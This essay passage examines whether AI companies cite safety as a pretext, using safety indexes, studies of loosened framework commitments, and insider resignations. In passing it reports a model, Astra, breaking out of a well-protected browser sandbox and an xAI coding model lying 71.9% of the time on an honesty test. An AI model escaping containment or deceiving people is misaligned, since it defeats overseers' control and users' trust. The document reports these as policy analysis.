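OpenAI has proposed safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, which would supply evidence of this kind. The company warns that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexities that nobody has studied. A reviewer could still ask whether the company set its target before it saw the results, and whether the tests covered the attacks it said it feared.

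## The charge that safety is a pretext

A company that decides for itself when exceptions to its commitments apply can cite safety to justify a decision it made for other reasons. Critics accuse AI companies of using safety as a pretext in this way, and the charge takes two forms.

One form of the charge is that companies cite danger to keep valuable models and research closed. The French developer Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, called it a risk in itself to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral competes with those companies and was responding to a review that had ranked it last on safety. The other form is that companies call a risk acceptable because they want to release a model or keep training one.

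### The argument and its premises

Both forms rest on the same argument:

1. Safety conditions are loose enough to fit almost any decision.
2. The company that decides whether a condition is met gains from one of the answers.
3. Companies' decisions have followed their commercial interest more closely than the measured risk.
4. So safety was not the reason for those decisions.

The first two premises show that a company could use safety as a pretext and might profit from it. Only the third is evidence that any company has done so.

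The first premise is true of some conditions but not others. OpenAI's Charter lets it publish less because of any "safety and security concerns", but its Preparedness Framework gave it little room to deny that Astra was Critical after the model broke out of a well-protected browser. Some of the newest promises are among the loosest. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause in frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), every such offer depended on companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. The offers did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

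Companies can escape precise conditions too. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that Musk's company xAI adopted in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. But because xAI had published a numerical limit, outsiders could see how far the model exceeded it.

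The second premise is sound, but which answer is profitable depends on what the company is deciding. A company may gain by exaggerating the danger of publishing its research or weights, but there is much less reason to suspect a pretext when it restricts a product it could sell.

The incentive to understate danger is easier to document. Karnofsky said the old version of Anthropic's policy, with its duty to pause, had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

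There are cases for and against the third premise. OpenAI's chief scientist said competition was a bigger reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4. Meta stopped releasing its model weights without naming a dangerous ability, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after losing its best argument that biological risk was low. On the other side, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5 off general sale although it charged the same price for it as for Fable 5. More examples could be added to both sides, so researchers have compared commitments across companies to find out which pattern is more common.

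### What the cross-company studies found

In July 2026 NPR carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a radio item about a "third-party review", the Future of Life Institute's index. Up to 3 June 2026, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. No company scored above a C+.

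The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached specified dangers. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute was judging one important kind of promise and did not count changes. It set no fixed weights for the indicators and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Axios cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

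The index also does not show whether a weaker pledge made any model more dangerous. Anthropic ranked first overall in the same edition that urged it to restore its commitment to pause. The company explained its change to that commitment at length, so WBUR's statement that the companies had "quietly" backed away does not fit Anthropic.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the study, and the researchers compared the versions and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They also noted that a company may strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public text, or do the reverse. Unless the company lists its changes and gives reasons, outsiders can hardly tell whether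 it has learned something or lowered its standards.

Gallagher takes her cases from Watchtower, a tracker run by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies. She sorts them into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. Her examples of evasion include Google, which had promised to run new evaluations when an update materially improved a model. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

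Google told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that additional tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which suggested to Gallagher that people had been using a new model all along. The tracker is good at finding such cases, but it cannot show how often companies break their rules because it does not count the times they follow them.

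*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, has the fullest count of changes to these commitments. It compares twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies and traces each commitment from the older text to the newer one. A change counted if it altered the commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the binding framework.

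The table adds up Zhu's figures for the five companies with the most changes. "Loosened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Company | Revisions compared | Loosened | Tightened | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |

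Anthropic and OpenAI mostly loosened their commitments. Meta tightened slightly more than it loosened, and so did Google DeepMind in the more recent of its two revisions. Zhu counted each commitment once, however important it was, so a company could weaken its pledge to pause and still count as tightening overall if it tightened a dozen smaller promises. This may explain why Meta's result seems to conflict with the Future of Life Institute's finding.

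The method probably makes the overall weakening look somewhat worse than it is. Zhu scored changes that both tightened and loosened a commitment as weakenings, and without those changes the share falls from 75% to 70%. The 75% also leaves out new commitments. If all of them count as tightening, the companies tightened or added about 250 commitments and loosened 230. That comparison is too generous, though, because it gives a minor new reporting duty the same weight as the loss of a duty to pause. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded the changes independently.

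Zhu coded only the wording of commitments and explicitly draws no conclusion about motive. A company may reduce the danger by replacing a useless test with a vaguer promise of better ones, but the coding would count that change as a weakening. A company may also grow more careless without changing its text.

Zhu also checked whether the companies' accounts of their revisions identified each change. Among revisions with a published account, 70% of the weakenings were not clearly identified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research. Companies are evidently less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. But a pretext is a false reason, and a company that does not mention a change has given no reason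 for it. Most of these unmentioned changes are therefore evidence of poor disclosure rather than pretext.

### Learning from experience or loosening the rules

The companies generally defend themselves by saying that their policies must change as knowledge grows. Williams and Freund agree that today's frameworks will not stay fit for purpose and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, makes the related argument that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

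This defence can be tested, because if a company's first rules are honest best guesses, experience should show that some were too strict and others too lax. A weather forecaster who keeps revising tomorrow's temperature downwards should have started with a lower figure. Thezvi records that Yudkowsky made the same point when he asked people who had trusted Anthropic's policy to "not always be surprised in the same direction".

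By that standard, OpenAI's April 2025 revision looks bad, since 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed became looser. The changes were not independent, because a single decision to simplify a document can loosen many commitments at once. A company might also have a good reason to loosen some rules if it made them deliberately strict when it knew little and has since learned more. But OpenAI's models became more capable over the same period, which should have led it to tighten other rules.

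The record would support the defence if companies tightened their commitments about as often as they loosened them, made both kinds of change after new test results rather than before launches, and dropped cheap rules as readily as expensive ones. If a company is correcting mistakes, a rule's expense should not predict whether it survives. None of the four studies sorted commitments by expense or compared each change with the test results of the time, so none can show whether companies' decisions followed their own interests more closely than the risks.

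A company's lobbying is another test of whether its safety argument is sincere. Anthropic said it could not keep its commitment to pause while rivals carried on, and a company with that problem should want a law that binds its rivals too. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own reasoning called for, though they allowed for an unfavourable political climate. Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53, and Amodei has recommended that legislation require a longer version of the company's 14-day wait. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their safety commitments.

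### Objections to the conclusion

Even if the third premise is true and companies' decisions have mostly followed their interests, safety could still have been the reason for those decisions, because a decision can serve both. A company that keeps its model's weights closed, for example, protects its revenue and also prevents anyone from stripping out the model's safeguards. Such a decision is not evidence about motive in either direction. Only decisions in which safety and profit conflict can show which one the company puts first.

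A company can have mixed motives without using safety as a pretext. In a hypothetical case, a company values the benefits of publishing a model's weights at 10 points and will withhold the weights only if its reasons for doing so total more than 10. Safety counts for 6 points and commercial advantage for 7, so the company withholds them. Because neither reason would have been enough alone, safety affected the decision even though commercial advantage counted for more.

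If commercial advantage had counted for 12 points, the company would have withheld the weights even without safety concerns. Citing safety alone would then be a pretext, even if its executives sincerely feared misuse. If both reasons mattered, a company that cites only safety is still misleading people. OpenAI avoided this with GPT-4 by citing both.

Two expensive decisions by Anthropic count against the charge more directly, because they are hard to reconcile with the view that safety never affects what a company does. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

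A critic can reply that companies make modest sacrifices to earn trust, then rely on that trust to get larger decisions accepted. That may sometimes be true, but the charge becomes impossible to refute if the critic treats every sacrifice as publicity. A fairer test is to compare what the company gave up with what it stood to gain when it went ahead. A sacrifice is also weak evidence about a company's other decisions. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for some of the military work it did accept.

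The known cases are also a biased sample, because critics look for broken promises and nobody reports on a model that a company quietly decided not to build. OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays, and the public learned of the requests only because the committee's chair testified in court. Suppose companies invoke safety 200 times and use it as a pretext in 20 of those cases. If outsiders learn of 80% of the pretexts but only 5% of the 180 honest cases, they will know of 16 pretexts and 9 honest cases. Pretexts will then make up 64% of the known cases but only 10% of all cases.

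The bias can also run the other way, because companies publicise their restraint and a successful pretext is one that nobody has exposed. Zhu's study partly avoids both problems, because it followed every commitment whether or not anyone had complained about it. Of roughly 540 existing commitments, the companies left about 43% materially unchanged, loosened 43% and tightened 14%. The unchanged ones rarely make the news. Some may be promises that the company does not keep, which a comparison of texts cannot detect.

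### What insiders say about motive

People who have worked at these companies know things about their motives that no document records. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes him and cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. The Fortune claim is more useful than a general complaint because it concerns a specific promise that OpenAI either kept or broke.

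David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic at the time that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected in particular to the company's practice of releasing models and then fixing the problems that appear, which he argued "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

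Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned a month before Robinson and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

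All three describe companies that care about safety but let speed and competition outweigh it. That may be as dangerous as pretext, or more so, because sincere people can persuade themselves and others to continue. But evidence of this does not show that a company lied about its reasons.

Staff who defend the companies concede much of the criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic openly cited competition when it dropped its duty to pause, so that decision is a poor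 example of a hidden commercial motive. Critics can still doubt its other argument, that the world would be less safe if Anthropic fell behind.

Defenders usually have money at stake. Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted by thezvi, says the senior Anthropic staff who helped draft the scaling policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Even sincere staff can also be wrong about what their employer will do. Ruben Bloom, another critic thezvi quotes, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason to trust the company.

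People who resign are also a selected group, since contented employees rarely leave in protest. A researcher who has seen one team given too little computing power may not know why the chief executive delayed or approved a release. Some people may be unable to speak. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so the shortage of similar testimony from Meta is not reassuring.

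Testimony is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Sutskever gained nothing obvious by admitting, while he still worked at OpenAI, that the secrecy around GPT-4 was mainly about competition. Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic's staff felt pressure to find their models harmless deserves similar weight, but his assurance that they resisted the pressure deserves less, because Anthropic benefits if people believe him.
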